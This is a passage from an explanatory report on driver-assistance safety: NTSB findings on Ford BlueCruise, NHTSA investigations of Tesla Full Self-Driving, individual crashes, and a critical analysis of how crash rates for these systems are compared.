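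The NTSB illustrated the possible benefit of that standard with a car travelling at 74 mph. If the car began braking at full force 146 feet from a stopped vehicle, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites a study by Doecke and colleagues (2020) that put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph. But at 74 mph the standard requires only that the brakes activate, so a car could comply and still hit the vehicle much faster than 39 mph. At the Philadelphia speed limit of 45 mph, the standard would require the car to avoid the Elantra altogether.

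### Recommendations and replies

On 31 March 2026 the NTSB made six new recommendations. The two on crash notification and data recording are meant to fill gaps in crash reporting.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems on keeping drivers engaged, reducing misuse, setting maximum speeds and requiring safety functions to work together |
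| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require cars to notify manufacturers of reportable crashes |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require cars to record data on Level 2 systems and related functions |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from objects in front of it and issues alerts soon enough to limit time spent looking away |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same monitoring improvements in new vehicles |
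| H-26-6 | Ford | In new vehicles, require emergency braking to be on with BlueCruise and set speed tolerances that limit excessive speeding |

The NTSB also repeated a 2022 request that NHTSA require new cars to detect drunk drivers and limit or prevent their driving. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on impaired-driving technology by November 2024, but NHTSA was still analysing public comments. Such technology might have prevented the Philadelphia crash and, if the Honda in the San Antonio crash had been new enough to have it, kept that driver off the road.

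It is harder to design a hands-free car that keeps its driver engaged. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs and colleagues (2024) in which sharing the steering with the automation made drivers more engaged, but says this benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. A hands-free system lacks that contact, so it depends more heavily on its camera.

Ford told CNN that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and noted that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, KVIA reports. This does not answer the NTSB's main criticism, which was that Ford designed the timer to reset after brief glances.

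Both recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles. Only NHTSA could order a fix for a defect in cars already on the road. Its defects office opened a separate inquiry, according to WardsAuto, and the BlueCruise investigation escalated after the fatal crashes, according to a Carscoops headline. It is unclear whether that investigation is still open or has found a defect.

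## Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised): crashes and inquiries, 2024 to 2026

Ford confines hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets, where it stops for traffic lights, turns at junctions and changes lanes. Tesla called earlier versions FSD Beta. It classes the system as Level 2, so the driver still has to watch the road constantly and correct the software's mistakes. Digital Trends reports that FSD has cost $99 a month in the United States since April 2024, half its previous price, so drivers can try it without much commitment.

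### More kinds of error, further apart

In most of the Autopilot and BlueCruise crashes, the car kept going when it should have slowed down. FSD can fail in the same way, but it can also start a manoeuvre the driver has no reason to expect, such as pulling away at a red light. An attentive driver can often see a stopped vehicle from hundreds of metres away, but has no such warning of a wrong turn unless the car shows what it is about to do.

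A driver has little time to correct a mistake, even when the car starts from a standstill. In an invented example, a car has stopped correctly at a red light, 6 metres from the nearest lane of cross traffic, and then sets off at 2 metres per second squared. It reaches the lane in about 2.4 seconds. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops the car after about 3 metres, well short of the lane. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, is more than a metre into the lane before touching the brake. The driver may also have relaxed because the car had just handled the light properly.

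*Tesla FSD gets worse at driving, NHTSA opens new investigation* describes a 2024 evaluation by AMCI Testing, whose drivers had to intervene more than 75 times in 1,000 miles. The car's errors included ignoring a red light and crossing into oncoming traffic. The drivers intervened about once every 13 miles, which is about as often as Tesla owners in the MIT study met tricky situations. Meeting them that often may have helped keep those owners attentive.

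If the software improves a hundredfold, a person who drives 1,000 miles a month will go more than a month, on average, between errors. The number of errors that nobody catches depends on both the car and the driver:

uncaught errors per mile = errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

If the new software makes a hundredth as many errors per mile as the old, a driver who used to miss one error in a thousand could now miss one in ten and let through the same number per mile. If drivers miss fewer than one in ten, they let through fewer errors than before. The AMCI figure doesn't measure how many errors ordinary drivers miss, because it comes from professional evaluators who tested the software over a short distance. Many of the errors the evaluators corrected might also not have led to a crash.

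### Watching the driver's face

Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes, according to Digital Trends. The change made monitoring stricter for drivers who read with one hand on the wheel, because the steering-wheel torque check could not detect that they were reading. Monitoring is presumably more lenient now for drivers who watch the road with both hands in their lap.

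Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the vision-based monitoring does not activate when the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The car presumably then relies on detecting torque on the steering wheel. If so, a driver could weaken the monitoring by putting on sunglasses, and the weight of a sleeping driver's hand might be enough to satisfy the torque check.

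In July 2026, somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car. Owners have also reportedly fooled the driver-monitoring camera with plastic doll heads. A US congressman cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers when he pressed the Department of Transportation about the problem. Such videos can't show how common the problem is, because people share the striking ones and some may be staged, but they give regulators a reason to test the camera on drivers wearing sunglasses and with the lens covered.

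Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also suggested that drivers need not always watch the road. When someone asked him in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". This contradicts Tesla's description of FSD as needing a fully attentive driver at all times, and texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state. Musk's answer implies that the monitor tolerates some phone use, although a social-media reply is poor evidence of what the software permits.

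### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. A camera facing a low sun may fail to show the vehicle ahead, and the resulting image can look much like one of an empty road. The car therefore needs a way to detect when its view is unreliable. Tesla developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

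NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The agency knew of four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either missed the problem or warned the driver too late. FSD also lost track of a vehicle in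 its path or never detected it.

This is a worse failure than being unable to see in fog, because the driver gets no sign that the car needs closer supervision than usual. A degradation alert can also come earlier than a collision warning, because the system doesn't have to detect an obstacle first. It can alert the driver as soon as the view deteriorates, well before any obstacle appears.

An early alert matters because fog and glare impair the driver's view too. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), an attentive driver needs about 109 metres to stop on a dry road. If fog limits the view to 80 metres, a driver at that speed cannot brake in time to avoid a stopped car. The driver has to slow to about 55 mph beforehand, and an alert just before impact comes too late for that.

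The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and the agency was also concerned about the updated system.

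NHTSA notes that Tesla, on an earnings call in April 2025, described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the camera system's degradation in glare. The agency does not endorse the claim and still lists glare among the conditions in which FSD may fail to warn the driver. If the claim is right, Tesla should be able to support it with tests of cars driving into a low sun before and after it added the capability.

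The figures of nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles are not suitable for calculating a crash rate. The 3.2 million are cars equipped with FSD, whether or not their owners use it, and only a small part of anyone's driving takes place in poor visibility. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. A timeline that Digital Trends published after the Fairfield crash of October 2026 lists no later step in the inquiry.

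### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, PE25012, on 7 October 2025, into manoeuvres by FSD that break traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The incidents injured 23 people and killed nobody. The agency describes three main patterns, and some reports fit more than one of them:

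| What the car allegedly did | Complaints | Standing General Order reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

All six Standing General Order reports in the top row describe a collision with other vehicles in the junction, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In at least some of them, FSD appeared to stop completely and then drive on against the red light. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix it there. A repeatable fault is easier to diagnose than a random one, but a fix at one junction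 does not show that the software handles similar junctions elsewhere.

Complaints are drivers' own accounts, and a driver who ran a red light has a reason to blame the software. The repeated incidents at Joppa are harder to explain as drivers shifting blame.

NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for obeying traffic laws. It is investigating whether FSD can make it impossible in practice for the driver to do so, because an unexpected manoeuvre may "forestall the driver's supervision". Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was going to do, and in some reported incidents the car appeared to move into an oncoming lane with little opportunity for the driver to intervene.

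Drivers had less time to react in the traffic-law cases than in most of the Autopilot crashes, where an attentive driver usually had several seconds. Better driver monitoring would help less in the traffic-law cases, since the driver might already be watching. It would help more if the car displayed its intended path early enough for the driver to intervene, asked the driver before crossing into an oncoming lane, or didn't make the error at all.

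In December 2025 NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to account for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It asked for what the car detected, what it planned to do, what it showed the driver, whether it classed the driver as attentive, and what the driver did. The agency also asked whether Tesla thought an attentive driver could have intervened. With those records, investigators could distinguish a driver who had no time to intervene from one who was looking at a phone.

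By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 Standing General Order reports and 4 media reports, a total of 80, up from 58 eight weeks earlier. It had also added violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect. News of an inquiry encourages other drivers to complain, so the increase does not show that FSD was getting worse. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage with FSD on and off, which would allow a fairer comparison between months.

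Railway crossings also connect the two inquiries. Digital Trends mentions a driver who said that FSD had not slowed for a crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he had swerved only at the last moment. If his account is right, the car made both the kind of error PE25012 covers and the kind EA26-002 covers.

Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately comment on the traffic-law inquiry but issued an FSD update the same week. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline does not show the inquiry being upgraded to an engineering analysis.

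### Which crashes involve the system?

When a federal crash report lists a Level 2 system as "engaged", the system was on at some point within 30 seconds of the impact. A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in that time, and the driver may have switched the system off, braked or pressed the accelerator in the meantime. The label does not show that the system was driving at impact or that it caused the crash.

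Several recent crashes have drawn attention to FSD, and they raise quite different problems:

| Crash | Apparent problem | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield, California, October 2026 | Failure of supervision | Whether FSD was on, and whether the car had warned the driver |
| Katy, Texas, June 2026 | Wrong driver input | Why the driver pressed the accelerator |
| Seminole County, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, October 2025 | Hazardous stop | Which system was in use, and why the cars stopped |

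**Fairfield.** Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were investigating a fatal crash on Interstate 80 and had closed four lanes with flares and cones. A Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Two officers standing behind the patrol car ran clear, and the two inside it suffered serious injuries. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that investigators said he was not drunk.

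Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on, though the car's logs could show whether it was. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* notes that the CHP gave no further details about whether the system had been engaged throughout, and the CHP has not released the car's model or software version. The driver may be telling the truth, but he also has a reason to put some of the blame on the car.

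If he is right that FSD was on, the car did not respond adequately to flares, cones and a parked vehicle with its emergency lights on, and the driver monitor did not wake the sleeping driver or stop the car in time. The monitor may have failed because he was wearing something that hid his eyes, the cabin was too dark, or he had fallen asleep only seconds earlier. If FSD was off, the crash is not evidence of how well it works.

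The crash resembles those at emergency scenes that led to Autopilot recall 23V838, and an earlier one in Fullerton, California, in June 2024. The Fullerton driver told police he had been using "self-drive" when his car hit a police vehicle parked at the scene of a fatal crash. An officer and a dispatcher saw the Tesla coming and got out of the way, according to ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system*. Police did not confirm which system was on, if any.

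On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Model 3 was heading east in Katy on a residential street that ends at a T-junction. It went straight on, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged FSD. But the car's data show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

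Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the software was on. He had engaged it, but his pedal input had overridden it. Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, had given much the same explanation three weeks before the NTSB published its findings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver kept the accelerator pressed after the crash.

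The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined the probable cause. The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, which also happens in cars without any automation. He may have been reacting to something FSD did, or have been less sure of the pedals after not using them for a while, but the NTSB has published no evidence for either. From what is known, the Katy crash is a poor example of the software failing to drive safely, but it raises the question of whether a car should let a driver accelerate fully towards a house.

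Two fatal crashes in October 2025 involved Teslas that had stopped on freeways. On 6 October, at about 9:25 pm, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A truck clipped its rear and pushed it into the side of another truck. On 31 October, at 3 am, a pickup hit a stopped Tesla in Mesa, Arizona. The website Electrek matched both crashes to Tesla's federal reports, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*. The Florida report lists the driver-assistance system's status as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero.

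Tesla had three entries withheld as confidential business information: the description of events, the software version and whether the road was suitable for the system. The public therefore can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD, or why they stopped. Electrek said the cause might be phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. TechRadar said the drivers might instead have fallen asleep or had a medical emergency, in which case the system may have stopped the cars by design.

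These explanations call for different remedies. Braking when nothing is in the way is a perception fault, but a car that stops because its driver is unresponsive may be doing what its designers intended. The fault would then lie in letting it stop in a live lane, which Christopher Hart warned about in his statement on the Williston crash. A breakdown or a driver's own decision to brake would also fit the little Tesla has disclosed.

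Withholding the details also makes other crashes hard to classify. TechRadar mentions a Model 3 that crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, killing its driver. This could be another case of a driver pressing the accelerator, but the published report doesn't include enough detail to tell. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal crashes in November, again from redacted records. Tesla may have a legitimate interest in protecting details of its software, but that hardly seems to justify withholding a basic account of why a car stopped on a freeway.

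### Tesla's case for the system

Tesla's safety case rests on the driver and the software working together. In *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*, Sukheja quotes Tesla's website as saying that FSD completes driving manoeuvres "under your active supervision" and that its features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla also publishes crash rates as evidence that the combination is safer than ordinary driving. On this view, a single crash with a sleeping driver shows that the driver broke the rules, and is little evidence of the system's overall effect.

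That is a fair objection to judging FSD by its most shocking crashes, and at Katy the data supported Tesla's account. The objection is less convincing where the driver could not have known that the cameras were failing, or where the car pulled out against a red light without warning, because the driver may have no time to correct such errors.

Tesla offered to sell Full Self-Driving in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport ministry described the name as misleading. The Dutch regulator had provisionally approved the system in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote could come in December at the earliest. In the United States the name remains Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

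## Do the systems change the crash rate?

Crash investigations can explain how a system and its driver failed, but they can't show whether the system makes driving safer overall. Investigators see only the crashes that happened, and a system that causes some crashes might prevent many more. Answering the question requires comparing crash rates, and every comparison so far has had serious weaknesses.

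### Why a list of crashes is not a rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, which usually means miles driven:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven

A crash count is meaningful only alongside the miles driven, since a thousand crashes would be a terrible record over a hundred million miles but a very good one over ten billion. Comparing crashes per mile with and without the system can still mislead if the two sets of miles differ in other ways. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, since they have no junctions and hardly any pedestrians. Teenagers crash more than middle-aged people, and few teenagers own a new electric car. New cars have better safety equipment than old ones. The definition of a crash matters too, because far fewer crashes set off an airbag than dent a bumper.

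Road type alone can produce a large difference between the crash rates with a system on and off. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 per million on other roads, and a new system changes neither rate. They drive 100 million miles with the system on, mostly on motorways, and 100 million with it off.

| | Motorway miles | Other miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
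|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 10 million | 90 + 30 = 120 | 1.2 |
| System off | 30 million | 70 million | 30 + 210 = 240 | 2.4 |

The system seems to halve the crash rate, although it has prevented no crashes. The difference disappears if an analyst applies each group's rates to the same mix of roads. If half the miles were on motorways, both groups would have 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 crashes per million miles. The analyst can adjust for drivers' ages in the same way, but needs crashes and miles broken down by age as well as by road.

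Deaths are also too rare to compare over short distances. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes. Analysts therefore tend to count milder crashes, often those that set off an airbag.

### What the Standing General Order collects

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report the more serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Until June 2025, they had one day after learning of a crash to report it if somebody had died or gone to hospital, or if it involved a vulnerable road user, and five days otherwise. According to the NTSB, an amendment that month made the deadline five days for all reportable crashes.

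The order doesn't require manufacturers to report how many cars they have on the road, how far people drive them with the system on, or crashes of the same cars in manual driving. The reports alone therefore can't show the crash rate with the system on or how it compares with the rate in manual driving. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and Lin and colleagues agree that the data suit monitoring better than comparison.

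*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) covers about 2,400 reports filed under the order up to July 2024, including some for more automated vehicles. Most of the crashes happened between 2 pm and 7 pm, and most in daylight and clear weather. People do a lot of their driving then, so without mileage by time of day and weather we can't tell whether the risk was higher or lower than at other times.

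The count also depends on which crashes a manufacturer hears about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85 percent of the total. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, and nine filed fewer than ten each. Yet Level 2 systems are common in other makes. Among 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla, 54 percent had lane centering.

Much of the disparity probably comes from differences in telematics, the data that cars send to their manufacturers. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes this way. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and Ford filed 35 reports over the whole period. It learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum its staff monitored, and of the fatal Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Since Ford took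 that long to learn of two fatal crashes, it probably never learned of some less serious ones.

Telematics may not explain all of Tesla's large share of the reports. Without the reports that came from telematics, roughly 415 remain from Tesla and a little over 300 from all other companies, so Tesla would still account for more than half. Tesla owners may use the systems for more miles or on harder roads, or they may crash more often per mile. We can't tell from the reports which of these explanations is right.

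Redaction makes the reports even harder to interpret. In a letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds the details of its crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA set aside more than half of the 956 alleged Autopilot crashes it reviewed, but outside researchers can't do the same sorting without those details.

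### The 40 percent fall

NHTSA made the first prominent attempt to calculate a crash rate when it closed its Williston inquiry in January 2017. It compared the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed before and after Autopilot-equipped Teslas from model years 2014 to 2016 received Autosteer. The rate had fallen by almost 40 percent, a finding that Tesla promoted, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The figures covered all driving in these cars, whether or not Autopilot was on.

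NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles behind the claim. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, sued for the data and received them in November 2018. They contained 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it, or 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles.

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows that the data lacked many of the miles driven before Autosteer was installed. To split a car's mileage into before and after, an analyst needs its odometer reading at installation. Tesla had supplied the last known reading before installation and the first one after it, and the two matched for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars.

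NHTSA handled the other cars in ways that made the earlier crash rate look too high:

- In 14,260 cars, the earlier reading was missing. NHTSA counted no miles before Autosteer for these cars, but it did count their 15 earlier crashes.
- In 14,791 cars, both readings were missing. NHTSA assumed that these cars had always had Autosteer, although three of them had crashes listed as happening before it.
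- In 8,881 cars, there was a gap between the two readings. NHTSA left out the miles in the gap, about 59 million in total, which is nearly as many as it counted for all cars before Autosteer.

A rough correction removes the 18 crashes that had no matching mileage and divides the missing 59 million miles equally between the two periods. That gives 68 crashes in about 94 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in about 265 million after, or 0.72 per million miles in both periods. An equal division is arbitrary, so this doesn't prove that Autosteer had no effect, but it shows that the 40 percent could come entirely from how NHTSA treated missing data.

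In the 5,714 cars with complete readings, the crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is poor evidence that Autosteer is dangerous. There were only 32 crashes before and 64 after, so allowing for chance alone, the true rise could be anywhere from 4 to about 140 percent. Cars wrecked before Autosteer became available could not have received it, so the sample may leave out some of the earlier crashes. Quality Control Systems itself doubted the data because, in its statistical model, cars driven further were less likely to crash.

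Emergency braking is the main confounder in NHTSA's comparison. Tesla had introduced emergency braking and forward-collision warning before Autosteer, but some of the earliest miles in the data were driven before either was available. Even a real fall in crashes might therefore have come from emergency braking rather than Autosteer. Quality Control Systems pointed out that NHTSA could have used Teslas of the same models and years without Autopilot as a control group. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its assessment "cursory".

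### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in 2018. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, the company reported one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2024, compared with one per 670,000 miles for all American driving. A year later, Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it.

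These very large ratios compare Autopilot, which was meant for highways, with figures that include every kind of road. The quarterly reports gave average distances without the underlying crash counts and mileages, and they didn't clearly define a crash. This makes it hard for others to adjust the figures for road type or driver age.

An earlier set of figures, from The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023), gives a better idea of where the difference comes from:

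| Driving | Crashes per million miles, according to Tesla |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Autopilot on, mostly on highways | 0.18 |
| Tesla with FSD on, away from highways | 0.31 |
| Tesla with neither on | 0.68 |
| All vehicles in the United States | 1.53 |

Teslas with neither system on already had less than half the national crash rate. This accounts for 63 percent of the difference between the Autopilot crash rate and the national average, so Autopilot doesn't explain most of the difference. That 63 percent presumably reflects newer cars, older and richer drivers, and how Tesla defined a crash.

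Comparing the first and third rows is fairer, but road type could still explain the whole difference if Teslas without Autopilot crashed on highways at about a quarter of their overall rate. That would be a large gap between highway and overall rates, so Autopilot may well have had some benefit, but these figures can't show how much.

FSD's figure is more interesting because highway driving can't be making it look better than it should, though the drivers could be. People who paid for FSD at that time may have been unusually attentive. They could also switch it off before a junction they didn't trust, so the harder parts of the trip would count as manual driving.

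### Insurance claims and police reports

Insurance claims are filed whether or not a car sends data to its manufacturer. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, compared claims for the Tesla Model S with and without Autopilot enabled. According to a summary by Quality Control Systems, claims for collision damage were 13 percent less frequent with Autopilot, but claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property showed no statistically significant change.

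The mixed result is hard to interpret. A system that prevented many crashes with other cars should also have reduced claims for damage to those cars, but a modest reduction could have been too small to detect. Insurance records show what equipment a car has, but not whether it was switched on during the crash. People who pay for Autopilot may also drive differently from those who don't.

Cicchino (2024) of IIHS went further in separating the effect of continuous control from that of emergency braking. According to the NTSB, the study compared Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure warnings. After adjustment for headlight quality, visibility and other factors, the cars with Level 2 did not have lower crash rates. IIHS concluded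 that these systems are mainly a convenience.

This comparison tests steering and speed control more directly than NHTSA's did, because both groups of cars had crash-avoidance features. The NTSB considers the benefits of forward-collision warning and emergency braking well supported by research, but doubts that continuous lane keeping adds further benefit. There is good reason to expect a difference, because emergency braking stays ready throughout a trip and requires no action from the driver, while continuous control works only when it is on and can lead the driver to look away.

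But the IIHS study compared cars that had Level 2 with cars that didn't, and drivers may have used it for only a small part of their driving. If they used it for 10 percent of their miles and it halved their crash rate during those miles, their overall rate would fall by only 5 percent. Distinguishing a fall that small from chance would take about 3,200 crashes in each group. If the system instead doubled the crash rate while it was on, the overall rate would rise by only 10 percent, which would also be hard to detect. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit for the average owner, but weaker evidence about what happens while the system is on. The systems in the study are also now at least seven years old.

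### Ten times safer, or three?

In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer said a car on FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* (May 2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, then compared them with federal data on crashes in which any vehicle needed towing. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made the correct comparison.

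Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan did so, and the advantage fell from ten times to about three, according to Electrek (2026). Even that probably overstates FSD's effect, since the average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average American car was 12.8. Koopman compared the claim to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called Tesla's statistics misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

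Tesla's split of the national average by road type doesn't solve the problem. The federal databases lacked a breakdown that matched Tesla's, so Tesla calculated how crash rates differed between highways and other roads in its own manually driven cars, then applied the same proportions to the whole country. If those proportions are wrong for older cars and other drivers, the "U.S. average" for each type of road is wrong too.

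Tesla also counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, compared with 30 seconds under the Standing General Order. The shorter window leaves out more irrelevant crashes but can also miss relevant ones. In the first batch of NHTSA's Autopilot review, 12 of the 55 crashes that followed an inadvertent steering override came five seconds or more after it. Tesla also receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, according to the senators' letter, so the most violent crashes may be the most likely to be missing from Tesla's count.

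### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla makes a better argument when it compares FSD with manual driving in its own cars. The company reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, chance could move the rate by only about 7 percent either way, so any serious error would have to come from how Tesla counted collisions or what it compared.

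In Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 summary of its evidence for FSD, the company says that cars using the system had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a category that includes emergency braking. EVwire gives the reductions by type of road:

| Type of road | Reduction in major collisions with FSD, according to Tesla |
|---|---|
| Highways | 44.7% |
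| Arterial roads | 68.8% |
| Urban roads | 49.6% |
| Local streets | 40.3% |

This comparison deals with several of the earlier objections, because the cars come from the same manufacturer and record crashes in the same way, and Tesla compares them on the same type of road. It also partly separates the effect of FSD from that of emergency braking. Against manually driven Teslas without active safety features, Tesla reports a reduction of 71 to 90 percent. The smallest reduction in that range is larger than the biggest one in the table, so manually driven Teslas with active safety features must have crashed less than those without them on every type of road. Part of the larger reduction is therefore due to the active safety features, or to the kind of car and driver that has them.

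The main confounder is that drivers choose when to use FSD. They may leave it off in heavy rain or unfamiliar roadworks, and take over when it starts to perform poorly. If a crash follows more than five seconds later, Tesla counts it as manual driving. This makes FSD look safer and manual driving look more dangerous, even on the same street. The owners who use FSD most may also differ in age and habits from those who rarely use it. These effects would have to be large to account for a 40 to 69 percent reduction, so I take the figures as some evidence that attentive drivers using FSD crash less. But Tesla has an interest in the result, and no one outside the company has checked it.

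Tesla's European testing provides almost no evidence about whether FSD changes the crash rate. The company says its engineering cars drove more than 793,000 miles on FSD in eight countries with no collision caused by the system. At a rate of one major collision every 5.3 million miles, the expected number over that distance is 0.15, so zero was by far the most likely result. A system with several times that collision rate would probably have had none either.

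Later figures suggest that the crash rate rose. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 950 airbag crashes in NHTSA's reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems for January to September 2026, compared with about 350 in the same months of 2025. Mileage would have had to grow 2.7-fold to keep the crash rate the same, and Motorhead says it grew by less. The newsletter is strongly critical of Tesla, and it compares crashes involving either Autopilot or FSD with mileage from Tesla's safety reports, which cover FSD alone. Drivers were also using FSD more on harder roads, with the share of its miles away from highways rising from 36 to 42 percent. The increase in crashes is a reason to ask Tesla for mileage covering both systems, but it doesn't establish that the software got worse.

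Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to require companies to report that mileage, along with the type of road and the operating conditions. Outsiders could then repeat Tesla's calculation, but drivers would still choose when to switch the system on. Random assignment would keep that choice from biasing the comparison, as it would in the studies of distraction. Tesla could give a free trial of FSD to randomly chosen owners and compare all their driving with that of the other owners. Crashes after a last-second takeover would count in the trial group's total, so nobody would have to decide whether to include crashes within five seconds of a takeover or within thirty.

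## How well the out-of-the-loop models predicted the accidents

Several drivers who crashed while using Autopilot or BlueCruise resemble the operator Bainbridge described in 1983, who watches a machine that rarely fails and can't take over in time when it does. That resemblance is only weak evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a model's predictions match later outcomes. A model can be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its mechanism, its size, or the conditions in which it appears. Even if people do supervise automation badly, an engineer can't work out from that alone whether a particular system will lead to more deaths or fewer.

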